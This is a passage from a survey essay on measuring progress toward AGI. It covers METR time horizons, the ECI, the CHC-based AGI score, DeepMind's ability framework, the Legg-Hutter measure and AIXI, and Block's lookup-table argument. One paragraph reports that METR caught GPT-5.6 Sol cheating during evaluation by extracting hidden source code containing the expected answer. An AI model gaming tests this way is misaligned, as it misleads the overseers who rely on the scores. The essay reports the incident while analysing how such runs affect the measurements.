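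The November update added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

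The same gap appears between ECI scores and performance on office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of METR's 80% horizon, based on models' ECI scores, with data from inside AI companies. For the same models, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

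Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam uses horizons converted from ECI scores, and Huxiu's 80% figure for Astra is 70 minutes, only about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. An employee who knows the code also finishes a task faster than METR's contractors would, so the same task counts as shorter. Real work also includes impossible requests, and if these make up more than a fifth of requests at every length, even a perfect system has no 80% horizon. Still, Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading METR's horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment people can give a model.

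### Long tasks and uncertain timings

As models improve, researchers need longer tasks to find out where they fail, and long tasks are expensive. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from human attempts. The rest had estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates the cost of timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks:

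2 people × 50 tasks × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

Specialists could easily charge more than a million dollars for that, or over $300 an hour. At the same rate, one attempt at a task by a thousand experts, each working 2,000 hours over a year, would cost more than $600 million. Nobody is likely to test Ngo's group version of AGI directly at that scale, but people could compare AI systems with projects that large organizations have already completed.

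Human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks, because people differ and METR often has only a few attempts at each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include this uncertainty. If the human times are all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be from 5 to 28 hours.

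METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long moves every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with easy ones and distort the trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

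Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such attempts. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

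### What a single number leaves out

Two models with the same score can be good at different things. Lee breaks the ECI down into separate scores for mathematics and software engineering:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra is ahead overall, but Fable is the better choice for programming. The formula uses a single number for each model's ability, so a model that is unusually good at one subject gets a score that may fit neither that subject nor the others well. The overall score also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. If half of them were about software, Fable might come first.

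A single number can still be informative if abilities tend to rise together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at science and programming, at least when the gap is large. The ECI is therefore more useful for comparing models from different years than for ranking the best models of a given month, which are often only a few points apart.

Equal steps on either scale may also be unequal improvements. By Fithian's analysis, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units like degrees Celsius. Without such units, he writes, people can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or whether one model was a big leap.

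Ho and colleagues find that ability rises in a straight line over time, while METR's horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially. These results are compatible, because the logarithm of a quantity that doubles at regular intervals also rises in a straight line. The same progress can therefore look steady or explosive, depending on whether a chart shows hours or their logarithm.

Some forecasts don't require evenly spaced units. Forecasters can predict when the horizon will reach a month if the trend continues, even if each doubling isn't an equally large gain in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues call joining benchmarks a sound framework for such extrapolations. But a forecast of a month-long horizon, or of an ECI of 200, is a forecast of AGI only if someone has first shown which value corresponds to AGI.

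## Testing memory and speed as human abilities

Psychologists have tested people's memory and speed for more than a century, and some researchers now give AI systems similar tests. These researchers regard general intelligence as a profile of cognitive abilities, and call a system AGI once it matches people on all of them. They might test memory by asking the system to recall a story, and speed by timing its answers. The score doesn't include the number of bytes or FLOP/s the system uses. Unlike the ECI, this method has a human reference point, so researchers can say in advance which result would count as AGI.

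### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three levels. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed come below it, and each covers several narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. Psychologists derived this arrangement using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. People who are good at one broad ability also tend to be good at the others, which is the main reason for putting *g* at the top. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory, though psychologists still debate its limitations.

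### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the CHC theory to define AGI as a system whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. Three of the ten are kinds of memory and one is speed, so memory and speed make up 40% of the score.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
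|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| **Working memory** | 2% | 4% |
| **Long-term memory storage** | 0% | 0% |
| **Long-term memory retrieval** | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| **Speed** | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

An earlier total for GPT-5 was 58%, because one table listed its working memory score as 5%. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but only two of those points came from memory and speed. On the other six abilities, GPT-4 totaled 18% and GPT-5 totaled 46%.

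The scores date from October 2025. In August 2026, the project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Tests of memory and speed

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In one test, the system starts with the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 and then reverses the order. A harder test presents a stream of images and a stream of sounds, and the system has to report whenever an item matches the one two steps earlier. It needs to get at least 85% right.

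To test long-term storage, the tester gives the system a new story of 3,000 words. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session and asks about the plot and characters. The system can't use external tools such as web search. Other tests check whether it still follows a user's preferences a week later, or can still carry out a procedure the user taught it.

Retrieval is how well a system recalls what it already knows. Six of the ten points are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in 60 seconds. The other four are for not making things up. For example, the tester might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. To earn these four points, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025)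 reports that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. Adam Khoja also helped create the AGI score.

The speed test has ten parts worth one point each, including dividing 72 by 2, saying "hello" as soon as a prompt ends, and drawing circles with a virtual mouse. A system earns the point for a part if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" is included in its time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5 was slow at tasks that involve images, sound or using a computer.

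Many of the tests have a pass mark, so a model can improve a lot on a test without raising its AGI score. On MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space, Khoja and Hiscott report a rise from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5. The pass mark on a version of this test is over 90%.

### A large store that takes in nothing new

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage even though it knows far more facts than any person. Developers store this knowledge in the model's parameters during training, and the parameters then stay fixed, so Khoja and Hiscott call such models "frozen". A person retains an estimated two bits or so per second of study, based on memory experiments, while a frozen model retains nothing from its conversations, even if its parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. More storage wouldn't help unless the system could also learn from new experience and keep what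 it learned.

Users can partly make up for a model's weak memory storage by pasting program files or records of earlier conversations into its context window, the amount of input it can take into account at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength in working memory to hide a weakness in storage. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and they don't scale to work that builds up over weeks. A real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

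A larger context window doesn't raise the text part of the working memory score, because the tests use short lists. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned the full two points on that part, although GPT-5's window is much larger. The larger window counts toward the reading score instead, where GPT-5 did better on long documents.

Speed is harder to separate from hardware. If GPT-5 ran on faster chips, it might overtake the average adult on some of the tasks it failed, and its AGI score would rise without any change to the model. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) points out that smaller models usually run faster than larger ones but aren't necessarily more intelligent. The AGI score limits this problem by making speed only 10% of the total and giving no extra credit for being faster than people.

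Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps in GPT-5's profile but thought long-term storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also lists ten abilities, but they are different ones. Eight are basic:

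- **Perception:** taking in information from the senses
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

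Problem solving and social cognition, which means understanding social situations and responding well to them, combine several of these.

The framework treats memory as one ability and judges it by how much a system remembers, how long and how accurately, regardless of how it stores the information. Losing a fact after taking it in is a problem with memory, whereas never taking it in is a problem with learning. Memory also includes the ability to forget information that is wrong or out of date. Measuring memory in bytes would miss this, because an outdated address counts the same as a current one.

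Speed is not one of the ten abilities. It is partly cognitive, because a system with a good strategy finishes sooner, but it also depends on the hardware and the network connection. DeepMind still recommends measuring response speed for every ability, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each ability, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should be representative of the population, except that everyone in it should have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, the testers calculate what share of these people the system outperforms on each ability. For example, it might outperform 95% of them on reasoning and 20% on learning.

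The framework keeps these percentages separate. A system below the median on any ability is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten abilities does at least as well as half the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as almost everyone.

The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are made-up examples, and DeepMind did not publish a profile of any real system. Good tests were still missing for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 the company offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests, according to its announcement of the paper.

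Testers also have to decide which tools to allow. DeepMind prefers to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz tests its ability to search instead of its memory. DeepMind leaves the choice of tools to the designers of each test.

### Weights and missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and because nobody knows how important each ability is for AI. They accept that other weights would be reasonable. Counting the three memory abilities as one, as in DeepMind's list, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to 29%.

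A more serious problem is that a high total can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia and be much less useful than people would expect from its score. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati instead changes how the scores are combined, using a generalized mean:

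M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one ability, from 0 to 1. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, M is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati's final score is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. The figures below start from the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

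| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final score | 7% | 24% |

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. The system with amnesia, which has nine perfect scores and one zero, then gets 25% instead of 90%. But the replacement value is arbitrary and has a large effect. Using one thousandth instead would almost double GPT-5's geometric mean, to 31%.

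Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the method, since a benchmark with easier puzzles would have given higher percentages. The calculation does show where progress would matter most under a strict standard. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% would lift the ordinary average by three points, to 61%, but would lift the geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

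### Whether abilities go together in AI

A person who does well on a reasoning test will probably do well on many other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than the other abilities.

Models that score well on one common benchmark also seem to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the differences between 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 is a perfect match.

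These results don't show that models have something like human *g*. Models with more training compute tend to do better on most tests, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern also has exceptions, even among text benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. The five benchmarks behind its 90% figure cover knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, and none tests whether a model can remember events from a week earlier. Abilities can differ widely within one model, as GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storage.

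Sühr and colleagues warn that the same test may also measure different abilities in people and AI. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of human reasoning, people complete visual patterns. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as text instead of images. For these models, the picture version seems to test vision as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give both versions equal weight and treat the result as a measure of only one kind of reasoning. Sühr and colleagues would go further and develop new tests specifically for AI.

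### Beyond a well-educated adult

The AGI score can't measure superintelligence, because it stops at 100%. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same single point for reading speed as one that matches human speed. Hendrycks and colleagues intended the score to measure human-level AI. They define superintelligence separately but give no test for it. A score of 100% is already demanding for a person, since it requires mastery of all ten abilities.

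DeepMind's percentiles also can't distinguish a system that is slightly better than everyone in the sample from one that is vastly better, because both outperform 100% of the people. DeepMind considered requiring a system to match the best person on every ability, but the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate, since a single exceptional recruit could raise it.

Memory and speed are among the easiest abilities to measure beyond the human range. A tester can keep adding words to a list, or wait longer before asking for them, until even the best system fails. Reading speed, measured in words per minute, also has no obvious upper limit. Social cognition has no comparable unit, so it is much less clear how a tester would distinguish a system slightly better than the best person from one far better.

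## Averaging over every possible task

A list of tasks or abilities depends on who writes it, and most lists stop being informative once a system passes human level. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Their formula, now usually called the Legg-Hutter score, gives any system, from an insect to a superintelligence, a single number between 0 and 1.

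They started from definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. They concluded that these definitions all described an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including ones nobody could have prepared for. The formula expresses this idea mathematically.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and after each action it returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. Rewards replace instructions because a tester can't explain a task to a dog or a simple program but can reward it for doing the right thing.

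In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a capable agent will notice this from the results and switch.

An agent's success in an environment is V, the total reward it can expect to collect there. Using this measure requires a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a cut-off, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. In these environments,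 rewards must eventually shrink or stop, and each environment determines how much early success counts.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has a very high K because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

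Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score is the sum over all computable environments:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Someone who answers 58 has found a pattern that fits, but is still marked wrong.

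An example with only three environments shows how strongly the weights favour simplicity. Agent A earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing elsewhere, and Agent B does the opposite:

| K | Weight, 2^(−K) | V for Agent A | V for Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.03** |

Agent B masters twice as many environments but gets about an eighth of the score, because the first environment has eight times the weight of the second and 256 times the weight of the third. A high score therefore requires an agent to handle simple patterns well, and doing very well at one complicated task adds very little.

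This is why Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score lower than a very basic learning program that only records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation. The basic program can exploit simple regularities in almost any task, while Deep Blue can only play chess. They don't know how people would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information.

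*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. This may overstate the problem, because there are so many complex environments that their combined weight falls much more slowly than the weight of each one as complexity increases. But any single task with a complexity of 100 has a weight of about 10^−30, so failing at it would not noticeably change an agent's score.

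### Unlimited time and memory

The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. Two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a microsecond per action and the other a thousand years. Memory use does not affect the score either.

Legg and Hutter did this deliberately. Several earlier definitions describe intelligence as achieving goals with limited resources, and Legg and Hutter call the mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real machine has limited resources anyway, and wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because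 its brain is much smaller.

They still consider efficiency an important aim of AI research, separate from intelligence itself. The score does include one kind of efficiency, how much experience an agent needs, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It chooses each action as follows:

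1. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with a starting weight of 2^(−K).
2. It adjusts the weights according to how well each environment fits everything it has observed so far.
3. It considers every possible course of action and works out the expected reward across all the environments.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again from step 2.

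Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Calculating K requires determining which of the shorter candidate programs eventually produce the environment and which run forever without doing so, and no general method can do this.

Ordinary programs, however, can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a program that stores AIXI's first actions in a table and looks them up. If the table is long enough, later rewards hardly affect the score. Such a program would need very little calculation but an astronomical amount of memory, and there is no general way to work out what the table should contain. Legg and Hutter accept that a giant look-up table could count as highly intelligent, because they care only about what a system can do.

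### Turning the definition into a test

K is incomputable, so a practical test needs a substitute. Legg and Hutter suggest using a complexity measure that also counts how long the environment's program takes to run, and testing agents on a random sample of environments. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, used such a measure for letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. People's results on the C-Test were reasonable, but it only asks them to predict or fill in letters, so it can't measure how well someone acts in a situation that responds to them.

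*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, describes a test whose interactive environments are random programs in a very simple programming language. The agents that Legg and Veness expected to be more intelligent got higher scores, which shows that the definition can produce sensible rankings in practice.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test for people, animals and machines of any ability and any speed. A real test has to end, so the examiner must divide the available time between simple and complex environments. Environments that are too simple or too complex for an agent reveal little about it, so their "anytime" test adapts the mix to the agent's level. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Complex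 environments also count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's formula.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use only environments that react immediately, are balanced in the scores they give, and can produce different scores for different agents. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does would fail the last condition.

The test has four versions. Two are anytime tests and two are not, and in each pair one version takes time into account and the other ignores it. A fast agent can fit more attempts into a ten-minute test than a slow one, so it has more chances to learn. Including time therefore makes speed part of what the test measures, which Legg and Hutter had avoided.

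According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the first results indicated that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". The prototype could still count as universal, because a universal test only has to set every examinee the same task, with a suitable interface for each, whether the examinee is a person, an ape or a program.

### The choice of programming language

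The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so does K. Adding a translator lets a program in one language run in another, so switching languages changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But a difference of 20 bits is enough to change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Suppose that another language swaps the complexities of the first and third environments in the earlier example, so that the first now has a K of 10 and the third a K of 2:

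- **Agent A:** 2^(−10) ≈ 0.001
- **Agent B:** 2^(−5) + 2^(−2) ≈ 0.28

Agent B now scores almost 300 times as high as Agent A, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter show how extreme this effect can be with an environment in which the agent's first action decides its entire reward. The agent gets no reward if it takes the action that AIXI would take, and the full reward if it takes any other. In a language that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. Any ordinary program, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum in some language. Hutter helped to create the score, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

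AIXI's behaviour can go wrong in a similar way, because its starting weights also depend on a language. A bad choice of language can make AIXI expect permanent punishment if it ever departs from some arbitrary rule. It then follows the rule as long as it expects at least a little reward for doing so, and never discovers that the punishment wasn't real.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural languages by how short a program each needs to imitate the others, and proved that this method gives no answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard language leaves open which language should be the standard.

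Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. The 2011 test offers some support, since small changes to its language left the results much the same. Legg and Veness also hadn't picked that language for giving good results, since it was the first one they tried. But this evidence covers only one language and its close variants. A definition of AGI as "a score above 0.6" would mean nothing unless it named the language.

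### Whether simple environments should count for more

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor, saying they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that simple and complex things exist side by side, as when particles form planets and people form nations. In machine learning, simple models can be quicker to compute and better at predicting new data, but this doesn't show that the world is simple.

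They also note that a weighted average is only one way to judge decisions under uncertainty. Another is maximin, which looks at the worst result. A third is minimax regret, which looks at how far a decision can fall short of the best available one. These can change the ranking in the three-environment example. Suppose that a third agent, C, earns 0.4 in every environment:

| Agent | Legg-Hutter score | Worst result | Largest shortfall |
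|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Agent A has the highest score, but C is the best by both of the other standards.

These alternatives stop working if the set includes every computable environment. One environment never gives any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. For any agent that doesn't act at random, another environment gives it nothing and rewards agents that act differently, so its largest shortfall is always 1. A weighted average can still rank the agents. With infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink eventually, or the total would be infinite. That justifies some decrease in the weights, but it doesn't show that they should halve with every bit.

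Dominitz and Manski would not include every environment. In their view, intelligence shows in working out which possibilities are realistic. Considering too few is overconfident, and considering too many ignores what people know. They admit that "realistic" is vague. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, defines "simple" exactly once someone has chosen a language.

### Generality depends on the mix of tasks

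In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar argued that a system can be general only relative to a particular set of tasks, how often each task comes up, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The proof considers a system that does better at one task than at another. If the pass mark is set between the two results, the system passes when only the first task comes up and fails when only the second does. Majumdar concludes that without a stated mix of tasks, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

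Nobody would seriously test for AGI with a single task, but smaller changes to the mix of tasks can also alter the result. Suppose a definition allows a system to fail 5% of the time. If the system fails at any task, making that task slightly more than 5% of the mix is always enough to disqualify it. Majumdar calls the necessary change "arbitrarily small", but the proof requires it to be larger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller change is enough only if the system is already close to the limit.

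The Legg-Hutter score meets part of Majumdar's demand, because its formula gives the weight of every environment once someone has chosen a language, but it sets no budget. People who claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra specified neither a mix of tasks nor a budget.

Another objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their score because they give simple environments more weight, so a method that looks for simple patterns can do better than others. This reply works only if their weights are reasonable, which is the assumption Dominitz and Manski reject.

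### Adaptability instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to give up generality as a goal. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either, and that it seems general to people because they can't see their own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

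Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said brains are general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Musk and Hassabis are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

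Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible", because no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. This is a good argument against making AIXI an engineering goal, but a weaker one against the score, because a system can be scored without mastering every environment.

They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a better goal. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns new skills, an idea close to François Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency. They expect specialized systems to do best, and write that the same AI should not handle both protein folding and laundry.

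SAI still doesn't settle which tasks count, because Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which they don't define. "Speed" also needs a unit, which could be hours or the number of examples a system needs. Faster chips could raise a system's result if the unit is hours, as with the speed tests in the AGI score, but not if it is the number of examples.

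### The score as a guide

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to explain what they mean by AGI and ASI, and write that this use is "not literal". They place AGI some way up the scale, ASI much higher, and AIXI at the top. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need to say exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins. They describe ASI more concretely by comparing it with people, saying it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

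Another option is to limit the tasks to those of present or future human interest, but excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A less drastic option is to choose a programming language that gives the interesting tasks more weight. Because the measure depends on the language, choosing the language is a way to adjust the measure.

AIXI has the best average performance over all environments, but a more specialized system may beat it on a particular benchmark. As the range of tasks widens, AIXI eventually outperforms such a system. AIXI also starts without any knowledge, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would require giving it the same training data first.

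Genewein and colleagues also use the score to link computing power to intelligence in theory. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power and time. But with brute-force versions, even steady gains in the score would require computing power to grow very rapidly.

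## Scoring performance against the resources used

The Legg-Hutter score ignores how much memory an agent uses, so a giant table of ready-made answers could count as highly intelligent. Researchers who reject that result have combined the two measures, judging a system's intelligence by what it achieves relative to the memory, experience, computing power or energy it uses.

### A machine that looks up its replies

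The philosopher Ned Block described such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His imaginary machine has to pass an hour-long test like Turing's imitation game, so its programmers first write down every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

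The machine's replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but it passes a test of behaviour by memory alone, and Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that the table would not fit in the universe. At about one bit of new information per character, each extra character of English doubles the number of plausible texts. For 300 characters that makes

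2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90

A very fast typist produces 300 characters in 30 seconds. The visible universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so even with one text stored on each atom, the table would need 20 billion universes.

The machine could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might type. The number of cases would then depend only on the judge's half of the conversation, and the table would outgrow the universe after about 530 characters instead of 270, which is still less than a minute of fast typing. A computer with 200 gigabytes could cover only about 40 characters of the judge's typing, even if it stored just one bit per case.

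Block had expected an objection about his machine's size, but he only needed the machine to be logically possible, because he wanted to refute the claim that intelligence is by definition a matter of behaviour. Shieber's reply doesn't refute that point, but it does defend the test in practice. Any machine that keeps up a sensible conversation for several minutes in our universe must store what it knows far more compactly than a table does, and work out its replies from that. Good behaviour within a generous memory limit is therefore much better evidence of intelligence than good behaviour alone.

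### Chollet's definition

Shieber's limit rules out absurd amounts of memory but doesn't distinguish between two machines that both fit on a desk. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a finer measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form:

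intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant information the system took in while learning. Difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal, so a system gets more credit for handling situations unlike the ones it practised on.

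Suppose three systems end up equally good at a task with a difficulty of 0.5:

| System | Skill | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
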